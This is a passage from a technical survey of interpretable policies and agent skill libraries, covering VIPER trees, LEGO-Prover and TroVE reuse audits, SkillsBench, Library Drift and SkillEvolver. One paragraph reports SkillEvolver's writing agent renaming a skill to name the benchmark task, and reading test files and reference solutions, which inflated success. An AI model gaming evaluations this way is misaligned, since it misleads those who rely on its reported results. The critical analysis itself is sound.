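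Bastani and colleagues illustrate the reason with a corridor. The expert walks left and then turns down at the last moment to collect a large reward. A copy that always walks left agrees with the expert in every state except one, but it misses the turn and gets no reward. Another copy always walks right and disagrees with the expert almost everywhere, but it collects a reward at the other end that is only slightly smaller than the expert's. VIPER's weighting favours the second copy. This suits someone who wants a tree that performs well, but it means a high-scoring tree can be a poor guide to what the network does.

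The trees matched or nearly matched their networks' scores:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. In cart-pole, where a controller pushes a cart to keep the pole on top of it upright, one question with two possible answers was enough. For Atari Pong, DAgger, the earlier method that VIPER builds on, needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score because it treated all mistakes as equally serious.

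### What the proofs cover

A program can sometimes check all the possible states at once because a tree divides them into regions with simple boundaries. Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified version of Pong with no opponent, where the ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen. They wrote the tree and the rules of motion as a logical formula and used Z3, an automatic solver, to check whether any permitted start could lead to a miss. The ball had to start in the upper half of the screen with its speed within set limits. If it always returned there within 40 steps, the same argument would apply from that point, and the tree would never lose.

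Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. This fault had not appeared in 50 test games, in which the tree averaged a perfect score. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix it either by adding a question at the top of the tree that led to a safer action in that situation or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses under the stated conditions.

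The original network didn't have this fault, which VIPER introduced when copying it. But Bastani and colleagues say they can't tell whether the network has other faults. The proof applies only to the repaired tree in this game. That guarantee is valuable if a developer runs the tree in place of the network, but it doesn't apply if the developer keeps running the network and treats the tree as its documentation.

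The other proofs are narrower. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used Z3 to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a simplified linear version of the physics. They also wanted to show that a controller returns the pole to rest after a small disturbance, but neither the neural policy nor its tree had this property, despite perfect scores. They had to train another tree to imitate a mathematical controller instead. They proved that this tree returns the pole to rest if all the starting values are within 0.03 of the target, again using an approximation of the physics.

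The researchers had no exact model of Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove that the tree wins. Instead, they measured how far the inputs could change at five randomly chosen states before the tree chose a different action. Each calculation took under three seconds. For a neural network trained for the comparison, a verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The comparison supports the claim that trees are easier to check, but five states provide little evidence about the rest of the game.

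The Pong tree also receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers that another program extracts from the screen. If that program mislabels part of the score display as the ball, the tree may respond correctly to wrong inputs. An audit of the complete player would have to include the extraction step. An audit of an option would also have to cover its stopping rule, since VIPER copies only the policy that chooses actions.

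### Can people read the trees?

The three-node cart-pole tree is easy to read, but a tree that a solver can check may still be far too large for a person to understand. The Atari Pong tree has 384 questions and 385 endpoints. An inspector can trace any one decision through at most 16 questions but, as with a tangled program graph, can't easily work out the overall strategy, which depends on hundreds of paths.

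*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes explainable policies from interpretable ones. VIPER's trees are explainable because a person can always trace which rules led to an action. Deep trees are not interpretable in the stricter sense, which requires that a person could do the calculations unaided. VIPER's training doesn't aim for interpretability in this sense, since it rewards good play but not trees that ask few questions.

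Smaller trees may be possible without a loss of performance. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees, although much smaller than DAgger's, don't strike the best balance between size and performance. A developer can also get a smaller tree by accepting a slightly lower score. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed 127 nodes, or 63 questions, to score 20 points out of 21, and another 642 nodes to score the last point. The smaller tree is easier to study, but it is a separate policy with its own mistakes, so findings about it don't apply to the larger one.

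## Voyager and LEGO-Prover: are the stored skills reused?

Since 2023, many language-model agents have stored their skills as ordinary code. An inspector who reads a stored function can't be sure the agent uses it, because the agent may never retrieve it, or may retrieve it and then write something else. By contrast, a decision tree that replaces a neural policy makes every decision, so inspecting the tree shows what the agent does. Developers have mostly judged skill libraries by how many tasks the agent completed, which doesn't show whether it reused any stored skill.

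### Voyager's growing library

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. It builds its library in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's belongings, surroundings and past results, such as crafting a stone shovel.
2. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. Its prompt contains the game's basic commands and the five stored functions that seem most relevant, and asks for generic, reusable code.
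3. Voyager runs the function and reports errors and progress, for example that the agent needs seven more iron ingots.
4. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests a correction. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.
5. If the task succeeded, GPT-3.5 describes the function in words. Voyager stores the function under an embedding of that description, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the embedding to find the function later.

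Voyager's results were impressive for 2023. It found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents it was compared with. It made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, the only one of those agents to make one. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tested Voyager without its library. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds over three runs. The last four tasks took place in a new world, where the agent started with no items.

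| Goal | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 | 7 |
| Stone tool | 11 | 9 |
| Iron tool | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond tool | 102 (one run succeeded) | no run succeeded |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (two runs succeeded) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| New world: compass | 18 | 26 |

The library contributed almost nothing to the 15.3-fold speed-up, since Voyager without it needed only one more round. The library mattered more for later goals and in the new world, where the agent could use functions from its earlier play. AutoGPT solved none of the four new-world tasks by itself, but solved three at least once with Voyager's library.

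The new-world results all point the same way and suggest that the stored functions helped, though three runs per goal is very few. The results don't show how the functions helped, because GPT-4 could either call a retrieved function or imitate parts of it in new code. The paper's main text doesn't report how often each happened, or how many stored functions the agent never needed again.

### Testing a program before storing it

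Voyager stores a function once a model judges that its task has succeeded. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter check before storing a web-browsing agent's skills. Its method, Agent Skill Induction (ASI), starts from a task that a language model judges the agent to have completed. For example, the agent might open a shop's marketing menu, click "All Reviews", search for "satisfied" and report two matches. The model then writes one function for opening the reviews and another for searching them, and rewrites the agent's list of actions to call these functions.

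Before running the new list, ASI removes everything after the last function call, so the agent has to finish the task itself. Otherwise, the list would end by sending the known answer, "2", and the test could pass even if the functions did nothing. ASI stores the called functions only if the model judges the result correct and every call changed the web page. Programs passed in only 15.6% of cases.

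On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, ASI raised the success rate of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.7% to 40.4%. An earlier method that stores untested written instructions reached 36.3%. On the shopping site, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues also gave the agent ASI's tested skills as text to read, and it succeeded on 39.0% of tasks, compared with 32.6% with untested text and 40.1% with functions it could call. Most of the improvement over untested text therefore came from better skills, and little from being able to run them.

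ASI tests a function on the task it came from. A function that passes has worked once, but it may never run again.

### What LEGO-Prover and TroVE claimed

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) applied a growing skill library to mathematics. The system turns a written proof into a formal one that Isabelle, a proof-checking program, will accept. Its skills are lemmas, small proved results that a longer proof can cite. The system's prover splits the written proof into steps, lists lemmas that might help, retrieves similar ones from the library and writes the formal proof. Its evolver tries to prove the lemmas the prover listed and to generalise stored ones. Isabelle checks every lemma before it enters the library, and this check is far more reliable than a language model's opinion.

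LEGO-Prover's library grew to 22,532 lemmas. With human-written proofs as input, the system solved 50.0% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics, while the best earlier system solved 45.5%. On the validation problems, it solved 50.4% with the library and 47.1% without it, a difference of about eight problems. The developers also inspected 135 solved problems and found that retrieved lemmas had helped with 24% of them. In about half of those cases, the model copied the lemma into its proof, and in the rest, it wrote a new lemma based on the retrieved one. However, these figures don't measure whether any lemma helped with more than one problem, as a reusable skill must.

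*TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) builds libraries of Python functions for answering questions about mathematics, tables and images. For each question, a language model writes 15 programs. Five may import functions from the library, five create a new function, and five do neither. TroVE runs them all, takes the most common answer and keeps the simplest program that produces it. It also periodically deletes rarely used functions. With CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, TroVE was more accurate on all 11 datasets than programs without learned functions. For example, accuracy rose from 5% to 11% in intermediate algebra and from 37% to 44% on image questions.

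### Following each lemma through the logs

In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si looked for reused lemmas in LEGO-Prover's published logs, which record the final, successful attempt at each solved problem. They counted a lemma as reused once if it appeared in two solutions. They searched for each lemma word for word, and also by name alone in case the model had changed the lemma's spacing or comments. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), they repeated the search on new runs with three later OpenAI models.

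| Source of the proofs | Successful proofs | Lemmas shown to the prover | Reused word for word | Reused by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | 495 | 1,233 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, all test problems | 189 | 583 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o, 20% of test problems | 43 | 121 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 10% of test problems | 21 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini, 10% of test problems | 20 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

No lemma was reused more than once, although the models were able to use lemmas. Of the 273 new proofs, 19 contained a complete retrieved lemma and 67 contained the name of one. The only name that recurred in the new runs was in a faulty step that LEGO-Prover's automatic repair rules replaced, so it did not appear in the finished proof.

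LEGO-Prover's developers had argued that many lemmas are useful as examples even when the prover can't copy them into a proof. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured what share of a lemma's words and symbols would have to be deleted or replaced for the rest to appear, in order, within a proof. If five of a lemma's 20 words and symbols would have to change, the score is 25%. They compared lemmas the prover had been shown with lemmas from the same library that it had not been shown, and with unrelated lemmas written by people.

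Lemmas the prover had seen were more likely than unseen ones to closely match at least one proof, which suggests that the model borrowed from them. But seen and unseen lemmas did not differ significantly in how often they resembled two or more proofs, so there was no sign of approximate reuse. For some problems, reuse was impossible because none of the lemmas retrieved for them were also retrieved for another problem.

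TroVE's developers had not released their logs, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran the system on its mathematics questions and got similar accuracy. Excluding imports of standard Python packages, the final libraries held 15 functions, all for three of the seven subjects. Two of the 15 contributed to more than one correct solution. A test for perfect squares was reused once and a test for prime numbers twice, a total of three reuses in 3,201 questions.

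### Giving both methods the same budget

If reuse was this rare, the higher scores need another explanation. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared LEGO-Prover with Draft, Sketch, and Prove, an earlier method in which a model translates the written proof directly and keeps no library. The original comparison gave both systems the same number of attempts at each problem, but a LEGO-Prover attempt takes more steps, and the evolver runs alongside it. Judging by the price of the model calls, one attempt used about six times as much computation with the GPT-4o models and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

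| Model and share of test problems | Draft, Sketch, and Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o, 5% | 25.0 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |
| o3-mini, 5% | 19.4 | 36.1 | 19.4 |

With the stronger models, LEGO-Prover lost its advantage when both methods had the same budget. That budget allowed LEGO-Prover as few as three attempts per problem, which may be too few for a library to become useful, so the researchers also ran the simpler method until it had cost about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. The simpler method still did as well or better, although with o3-mini the researchers ran out of money before the costs were equal.

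The results for GPT-4o and o3-mini come from subsets of about 12 to 49 problems, so they are better evidence that the library made no large difference than that it did harm. LEGO-Prover's score with GPT-4o-mini is far below the 50% that its developers reported with an older model, while the simpler method came close to its own published score. Something may have stopped LEGO-Prover from working properly in the new runs. That wouldn't affect the reuse counts from the original logs, which also show no reuse.

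### Why a library can seem to help

Writing a lemma can help with a proof even if no later proof uses it. It splits a hard problem into parts that the model can attempt separately, and when a part fails, the evolver tries it again. Extra attempts also help on their own. If each attempt at a problem had an independent 1% chance of success, 50 attempts would solve it about 40% of the time, and 300 attempts about 95% of the time. Real attempts by the same model aren't independent, so the effect would be smaller, but a system that makes six times as many attempts without counting them all should still score higher.

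LEGO-Prover's test without the library couldn't isolate the library's effect, because it also removed the evolver, taking away computation and retries along with the stored lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues made a smaller change. They gave each problem a private library, which prevented only sharing between problems. This version solved one fewer of 12 problems than the original, but the test is weak because so few problems have little to share.

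Their test of TroVE was larger. They prevented the model from importing library functions but still let it write 15 programs per question. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory, and it also rose in intermediate algebra and in counting and probability. Two of the three increases were statistically significant. The full system did slightly better only in geometry, where its library contained nothing but import statements. A majority vote over 15 programs seems to have produced most of TroVE's gains in mathematics.

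### Where reuse is real

These findings may be due more to competition mathematics than to skill libraries. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions in TroVE's mathematics dataset are too varied to share much beyond what standard Python packages already provide. The small Rubik's cube in the previous section also had too little repetition for skills to help. The researchers leave open whether LEGO-Prover and TroVE could learn reusable skills from more suitable tasks.

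The retest of TroVE did not cover tables or images, and there is some evidence of reuse on tables. Wang, Neubig and Fried asked six people to check 100 answers to table questions. Checking took 17.5 seconds per answer with TroVE's shared functions and 30.7 seconds when every program had its own functions, although the programs made a similar number of function calls. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 87% and 88%. Checking was plausibly faster with shared functions because people had to work out each one only once. TroVE also deletes rarely used functions, but this is weaker evidence of reuse because a function needs only two uses to survive, even after 5,000 questions.

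Reuse is clearest when tasks share steps. DreamCoder's sorting program calls functions learned for simpler tasks, and CODE-SHARP's skills pass control to earlier ones. Most tasks on a shopping site begin with a search. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tested the skills their agent had learned on a simulated shop by running it on the website of Target, an American retailer. The agent called its stored search function, and the average task took 3.4 steps, compared with 5.4 without skills. A function for sorting products didn't transfer, because it was written for a drop-down menu and Target's site opens a sidebar. The researchers used only ten test queries per website and didn't equalise computation, though extra computation alone wouldn't explain why the agent needed fewer steps.

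Evidence from other systems is mixed. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues cite DynaSaur, a 2024 agent that achieved record results on a benchmark for general assistants while rarely reusing its library. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes an agent that checks other agents' work, reports how often the agent used each of its 18 skills on different benchmarks. The agent used the spreadsheet skill several times as often on a spreadsheet benchmark as elsewhere, but people wrote those skills, so the figures don't show whether agents can learn reusable ones. Li cites SkillFlow-Bench, a test of skill learning over a sequence of tasks, in which agents could use skills often without gaining much from them.

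### What an inspector needs from usage records

About 94% of the lemmas in LEGO-Prover's library never reached the prover in any of the successful attempts in the original logs. Reading the whole library would therefore reveal very little about how the system solves problems, even though every lemma has an exact statement and a machine-checked proof, which should make the library easy to audit. To find out whether a skill has played any part in the agent's behaviour, an auditor needs a record of its use, because the code shows only what the skill would do if the agent ran it.

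To show whether a skill was reused, the record should include both the agent's prompt and the final version of what it ran. A list of retrieved skills isn't enough, because the prover ignored most of the lemmas it received. A list of function calls is better evidence, but it would miss skills that the agent imitated without calling, and it could include a call that the system later replaced, like the one recurring name in the new LEGO-Prover runs. To find out whether a skill improved the result, the inspector also has to repeat the task without it, using the same budget.

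Usage records can help inspectors decide which skills to check first. In *SkillForge* (2026), a language model compares a flagged skill's definition with the situations in which the agent used it, then decides whether to keep or revise the skill. An inspector could make the same comparison. Skills with no recorded uses can be checked later, but they could still do harm, because the agent might retrieve one for its next task.

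Reuse also determines how much work a shared library saves an inspector. If an agent writes a new lemma or function for nearly every problem, inspecting each one covers only a single problem, and the inspector might do better to check the finished proof or program directly.

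## When skill files accumulate: library drift and its repair

Agents built on current language models mostly keep their skills as skill files, a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025. Each skill is a folder that contains a SKILL.md document and can also hold scripts, templates and reference material. The document begins with a name and a short description, then gives instructions in ordinary language. A skill for filling in PDF forms, for example, might contain a page of steps and a script that lists a form's fields.

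The model chooses a skill by its name and description, then reads its instructions and opens its other files only when needed. The harness, the program that connects the model to its files and tools, manages this loading.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skill files, with some duplicates between collections. Among those the researchers could download, the median SKILL.md was 4.8 kilobytes, or roughly 800 words. An inspector can read that in a few minutes, but reading it doesn't show whether the skill helps or what happens when an agent accumulates hundreds of skills.

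### Skills written by people and by models

The first version of the SkillsBench study, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks from fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and software engineering. A fixed program marked each attempt pass or fail. The agents worked without skills, with skills people had selected for the task, or with skills the agents had written themselves just before starting. To keep answers out of the human-selected skills, the researchers rejected any that contained a task's filenames, constants or exact solution commands.

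Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 percentage points before rounding. In five of the seven combinations, agents also wrote their own skills, and the average pass rate for those five fell by 1.3 points. In the current version, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations, curated skills add 16.6 points, while self-written skills lower the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three combinations tested. Li, Liu and colleagues found that agents sometimes never opened the files they had written, spent effort on writing that they needed for the task, or followed confident but wrong instructions.

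These agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they could record only what the model already knew. The result is good evidence against writing skills that way, but it doesn't show that models can't learn useful skills from experience. It also tells us little about large libraries, because each *SkillsBench* task came with only a few skills. This limitation is common. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that nearly all evidence for skills comes from hand-picked ones, whereas agents in ordinary use choose from whatever is installed.

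Even curated skills sometimes hurt performance. In the first version, 16 of the 84 tasks had lower pass rates with skills, and Jiang and colleagues report in their survey that the largest drop was 39.3 points. In the current version, 13 of 87 tasks did worse, but the largest drop was only 7.4 points. Some harmful skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, and others replaced a method the agent would have used successfully on its own.

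### The Library Drift experiment

In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied skills that a model writes from its own failures. They define library drift as the point at which a growing library makes an agent perform worse than it would with no skills. They attribute this to unhelpful skills, which accumulate, make the useful ones harder to find, and mislead the agent without causing any visible error.

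Their tasks came from MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python programming problems. They removed about 273 that Claude Opus 4.7 solved in all five trial runs and picked 100 of the rest at random, 60 for training and 40 for testing. The model had to answer in a single call, without running its code. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, an extended version of the study, describe each round of the system's loop in more detail:

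1. The model attempts the test tasks and then the training tasks. For each task, a router gives it one skill or none. If the library has more than 20 skills, a search first narrows the choice.
2. For every failed training attempt, the same model acts as a critic. It judges whether the skill helped, hurt, made no difference or didn't apply, and labels the mistake.
3. When at least three failures share a label, the model writes a skill of up to 1,500 characters. It states when the skill applies, the main idea, common pitfalls and what to check before answering. A general authoring guide sets the format and style.
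4. A curator scores the skills and retires those that do badly.

The curator's score for a skill is

contribution = (successes − failures) ÷ trials

The curator retires a skill that has had at least 100 trials and scores −0.10 or lower. A skill with 45 successes and 55 failures would just meet both thresholds. The library holds at most 50 active skills, so when a new one would exceed the limit, the curator retires the lowest-scoring skill. Retired skills stay on record with their results, so an inspector can check why the agent stopped using them.

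"Contribution" is a misleading name for this score, because the score doesn't compare success with and without the skill. The model solved about a quarter of the test tasks unaided. The curator would retire a skill that raised success on such tasks from 25% to 40%, because it would score −0.20, but keep one that lowered success on easier tasks from 90% to 70%, because it would score +0.40. *Ratchet*, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, defines a skill's true contribution as its gain over no skill, then assumes that the score estimates that gain correctly.

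### What the full system and its variants achieved

The researchers ran each version three times for 100 rounds. In the table, "gain" is the average share of test tasks solved in the last ten rounds minus the average in the first ten, so +0.328 is a rise of 32.8 percentage points.

| Version | Gain | Test tasks given a skill | Active skills at the end | Retired skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.328 | 73% | 50 | 89 |
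| Skills written but never used | +0.002 | 0% | 42 | 15 |
| Top search result always used | +0.077 | 98% | 42 | 69 |
| No authoring guide | +0.187 | 80% | 50 | 84 |
| Hasty retirement | −0.019 | 19% | 2 | 51 |
| Limit of 100 active skills | +0.317 | 75% | 100 | 55 |

The full system more than doubled the model's success on new tasks, which is strong evidence that a model can write useful skills once it has failures to learn from. But part of the gain may have come from test results influencing which skills were kept. If the test score stayed well below its best level for five rounds, the system could restore the library from the best round.

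The router seems to have mattered more than the authoring guide, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues call the most valuable component because removing it reduced the gain by 0.141. In their table, always using the top search result, without letting the model choose another skill or none, reduced the gain by 0.251. Removing either of two filters against duplicate skills slightly improved the system's results.

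With hasty retirement, the curator judged skills after 20 trials and removed any that scored 0 or lower. The library shrank to two skills, and performance fell slightly in all three runs. The average loss of 0.019 is less than one test task out of 40, so the main harm was missing nearly all of the possible gain.

### Why 20 trials are too few

A good skill can have a run of bad luck, especially when the model uses it on hard tasks. Zhang, Cui and colleagues estimate the possible error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

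ε = √( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2N )

N is the number of trials, and δ is the accepted chance of an error larger than ε. If δ is one in 1,000, the formula gives an ε of 0.44 after 20 trials and 0.20 after 100. By this calculation, a judgement after 20 trials could be almost uninformative.

The formula applies to values between 0 and 1, such as a success rate. The curator's score runs from −1 to +1, so the correct margins are twice as large: 0.87 and 0.39. Reducing the margin to 0.20 would take about 400 trials, so the bound doesn't prove that 100 are enough.

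Judging a skill after 100 trials instead of 20 makes it much less likely to be retired by mistake. Suppose a skill really succeeds 60% of the time, so its true score is +0.20. The hasty rule retires it if it succeeds in ten or fewer of its first 20 trials, a probability of about 24%. The standard rule retires it if it succeeds in 45 or fewer of 100, a probability of about 0.2%. The hasty rule's threshold is also stricter, but even with the standard threshold, the risk after 20 trials would be about 13%. The real risks are somewhat different because the curator checks skills repeatedly and the agent repeats the same 60 training tasks.

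Hasty retirement may have failed partly because the score ignores how hard the tasks are, not just because of bad luck. The hasty rule eventually removes any skill that succeeds less than half the time. On tasks that the model rarely solves alone, this could include most of the useful skills.

The *Ratchet* paper also derives a guarantee that performance can't fall more than 0.35 below the level without skills. In this experiment, the success rate without skills was about 0.26, so the guarantee holds even if success falls to zero. The guarantee also depends on the faulty assumption that the score measures improvement over using no skill.

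### Does a larger library make an agent worse?

The experiment doesn't test unlimited growth directly, because Zhang, Cui and colleagues never removed the limit on active skills or turned retirement off. The version with unused skills shows only that a skill has no effect if the model never sees it, and the version with hasty retirement leaves too few skills. The closest test doubled the limit to 100. The average gain was almost the same, but the results varied much more, from +0.172 to +0.440. The study therefore shows that a maintained library can help and that bad maintenance can waste it, but not that an unmaintained library declines.

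The detailed tests also cover only one benchmark and one model. In *Ratchet*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues also ran 20 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and the best round scored 22 points above the start. But the best of many rounds tends to look good by chance. On the Python tasks, even the version that never used its skills had a best round nine points above its start.

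A decline with size would be a new form of an old problem. In the 1980s, Steven Minton worked on PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules for choosing its next step. The program had to check its rules against each new situation, and with enough rules, the checking could take longer than the planning it saved. Minton called this the utility problem and measured a rule's value as

utility = average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies − average cost of checking it

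A rule that saves 100 milliseconds but applies once in 100 checks saves one millisecond per check on average. If each check takes two milliseconds, the program runs faster without the rule, even though the rule is correct and sometimes very useful. Skill files add similar overhead because their descriptions take up space and the model has to choose among them. A badly chosen skill may also turn a success into a failure, which Minton's formula leaves out.

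In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how the size of a skill collection affects skill selection. They gave agents between 5 and 100 skills, including those that *SkillsBench* pairs with the task. They also tested how well a search program or an agent could pick the right skills from the same collections without doing the task. In the table, precision is the share of chosen or opened skills that belonged to the task.

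| Skills available | Precision of the search program's first choice | Precision of an agent asked only to choose | Precision of skills opened during the task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.3% | 70.0% | 29.6% | 36.4% |
| 20 | 84.1% | 70.6% | 14.7% | 37.7% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 63.7% | 3.3% | 39.3% |

Agents solved about as many tasks with 100 skills as with five, even though their precision fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. With 100 available, they still opened more than half of the skills that belonged to the task, but they also opened many others. An agent that opens the one right skill and 29 wrong ones has a precision of 3.3%. Some of the other skills they opened may have helped, since skills for similar tasks can contain useful steps.

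Adding similar skills to a library made choosing the right one harder than adding unrelated skills did. When the extra skills resembled the right one, the search program's precision fell from 70.5% with five skills to 53.4% with 100. When they were unrelated, it fell only from 96.6% to 93.2%. A library that keeps adding near-copies of its own skills would have the larger drop in precision, and agents do produce such libraries. In *ContinualSkillBench*, where agents work through sequences of 100 related tasks, weaker models built larger and more fragmented collections. Keeping explicit skills in that benchmark worked about as well on average as leaving earlier attempts and feedback in the model's context.

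Other evidence on size is mixed. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,000 skill files, cites a finding that the benefit of skills becomes brittle when agents search among 34,000 real ones. In *SkillsBench*, scores rose 19.0 points on tasks with two or three curated skills and 10.1 points on tasks with four or more, though the latter may simply have been harder to help with. Li lists a "maintenance-off collapse" among the failures reported in recent papers, and judges that searching a library as one flat list can work less well as the library grows. These results make decline plausible for large or repetitive libraries, but they don't establish a size at which it begins.

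### Checking a skill before admitting it

Retirement removes a bad skill only after the agent has used it many times, while an admission check tries to catch it earlier. LEGO-Prover's proof checker and the repeat runs in Agent Skill Induction are admission checks for code, which a computer can run. Instructions in plain language need a different kind of check, because a sentence can be clear and still lead an agent to do the wrong thing.

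*SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate agent, the Auditor, for this purpose. It starts with a training version of a task, whose data and filenames differ from those in the final test. Four agents attempt this version with different strategies. A writing agent compares their successes and failures and drafts a skill, and the Auditor decides whether to accept it. Four new agents then try the task with the skill installed, and the writing agent revises the skill.

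The Auditor works in a fresh session and sees the skill, the training task and the recorded attempts, but not the writing agent's reasoning. This matters because the writing agent may understand an instruction that a new reader would find incomplete. The Auditor applies a fixed list of checks and rejects a skill if, for example:

- it contains names, numbers or filenames copied from the training task;
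- it fixes a value that may change between tasks, without telling the agent to work it out again;
- it puts its main script so far down that an agent may never run it;
- no agent ran its main script, even though most of their attempts failed.

An inspector could make the first three checks by reading the skill. The last needs a record of use.

On 83 SkillsBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 29.9% without skills, 43.6% with human-curated skills and 56.9% with SkillEvolver's. (The last figure is uncertain, because the paper's results for separate groups of tasks average to about 62%.) These results strengthen the case that models can write good skills from experience, but they don't show that models write better general skills than people, because SkillEvolver could tune each skill on a close variant of the final task. When the recorded attempts left a gap, the writing agent could also read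 that variant's tests, and then its reference solution.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues didn't test the system without the Auditor. A second round of attempts and revision raised success from 48.2% to 56.9%, but both figures include an audit. Their examples suggest that the Auditor can miss a problem even when it is visible in the text. In a planning task, all the attempts failed until the writing agent changed the skill's description to name the SkillsBench task. Agents then opened the skill and succeeded on every attempt. The new description identifies the benchmark, so it seems the Auditor should have rejected it.

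In another task, agents had to fill in a form for a California small-claims court. They succeeded in all four attempts without a skill and failed in all five with one. SkillEvolver had practised on a medical form and learned to leave a field empty if the instructions didn't mention it. That was right for the medical form, but the court form has boxes that the applicant must tick "no" when a topic doesn't apply. The Auditor had no evidence against the rule, because it contained no copied names and agreed with every recorded attempt, but a person who knew court forms could have spotted the mistake by reading one sentence.

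These checks are meant to catch unintentional mistakes, so detecting a deliberately malicious skill would require other checks. SkillEvolver also doesn't maintain a library. It can approve a new skill for one task without testing whether the skill's description will lead agents to choose it over a better skill on another task.

### Why skill files help, and what a reader can learn

Jiang, Huang and colleagues also studied how skills change an agent's work. They collected successful and failed attempts at each task and gave them to agents either as cleaned-up records or as a skill file distilled from the same attempts. They compared 528 sets of three runs, one with the records, one with the skill and one with neither. The agents succeeded in 61.9% of the runs with a skill, 59.1% with neither and 55.9% with the records.

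A language model judged how the skill had affected each run. In 65.7% of cases, it chose "procedural anchoring", meaning the skill supplied a usable order of steps, a checklist or a plan for testing the result. In only 4.5%, it chose "knowledge injection", meaning the skill supplied facts the agent lacked. Jiang, Huang and colleagues conclude that skills mainly steady an agent's behavior.

The 65.7% is a share of all runs with a skill, not just those that succeeded because of it. Agents without a skill succeeded almost as often, so many of the "anchored" runs would probably have succeeded anyway. A person checked the researchers' classification of successes and failures, but the researchers report no such check for the judgements about why a skill helped. Since skill files consist mostly of procedures, the model may also have chosen "procedural anchoring" because it described the file, even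 when the file made little difference.

The changes in specific types of failure support the conclusion more directly. Failures to set up the software environment fell from 5.3% without a skill to 0.2% with one, and outputs in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Logic errors in solutions hardly changed, going from 8.3% to 7.4%. Skills also introduced a new kind of failure in 10.0% of runs, where the agent misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance, for example by following it after a condition had changed.

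In tests of two agents on three benchmarks, skills written from five successful attempts always improved scores over having no skill, by 11 to 29 points, while skills written from five failures always lowered them, by 2 to 11 points. The researchers apparently tested each skill on the task it came from, so the gains may partly come from repeating a known solution. Still, knowing which attempts produced a skill gives an inspector useful evidence that the finished text may not contain.

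If skills mostly make an agent more consistent, reading a skill is a poor way to explain its effect. An auditor can notice an unusual fact and look it up, but an instruction such as "check the output format before finishing" looks like something a competent agent would do anyway. Whether the instruction matters depends on how often the agent would otherwise forget to check, which the skill file doesn't record.

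The same text can therefore affect different models differently. Using the same harness and the same curated skills, Li, Liu and colleagues measured a gain of 25.7 points for GLM 5.1 and 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. An auditor can still find risky instructions by reading the text, as with the rule about empty fields. To explain a gain, the auditor again needs runs without the skill, and ideally runs without particular sentences. If one sentence raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%, an auditor would need nearly 400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

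## Shortening skill files: what is lost

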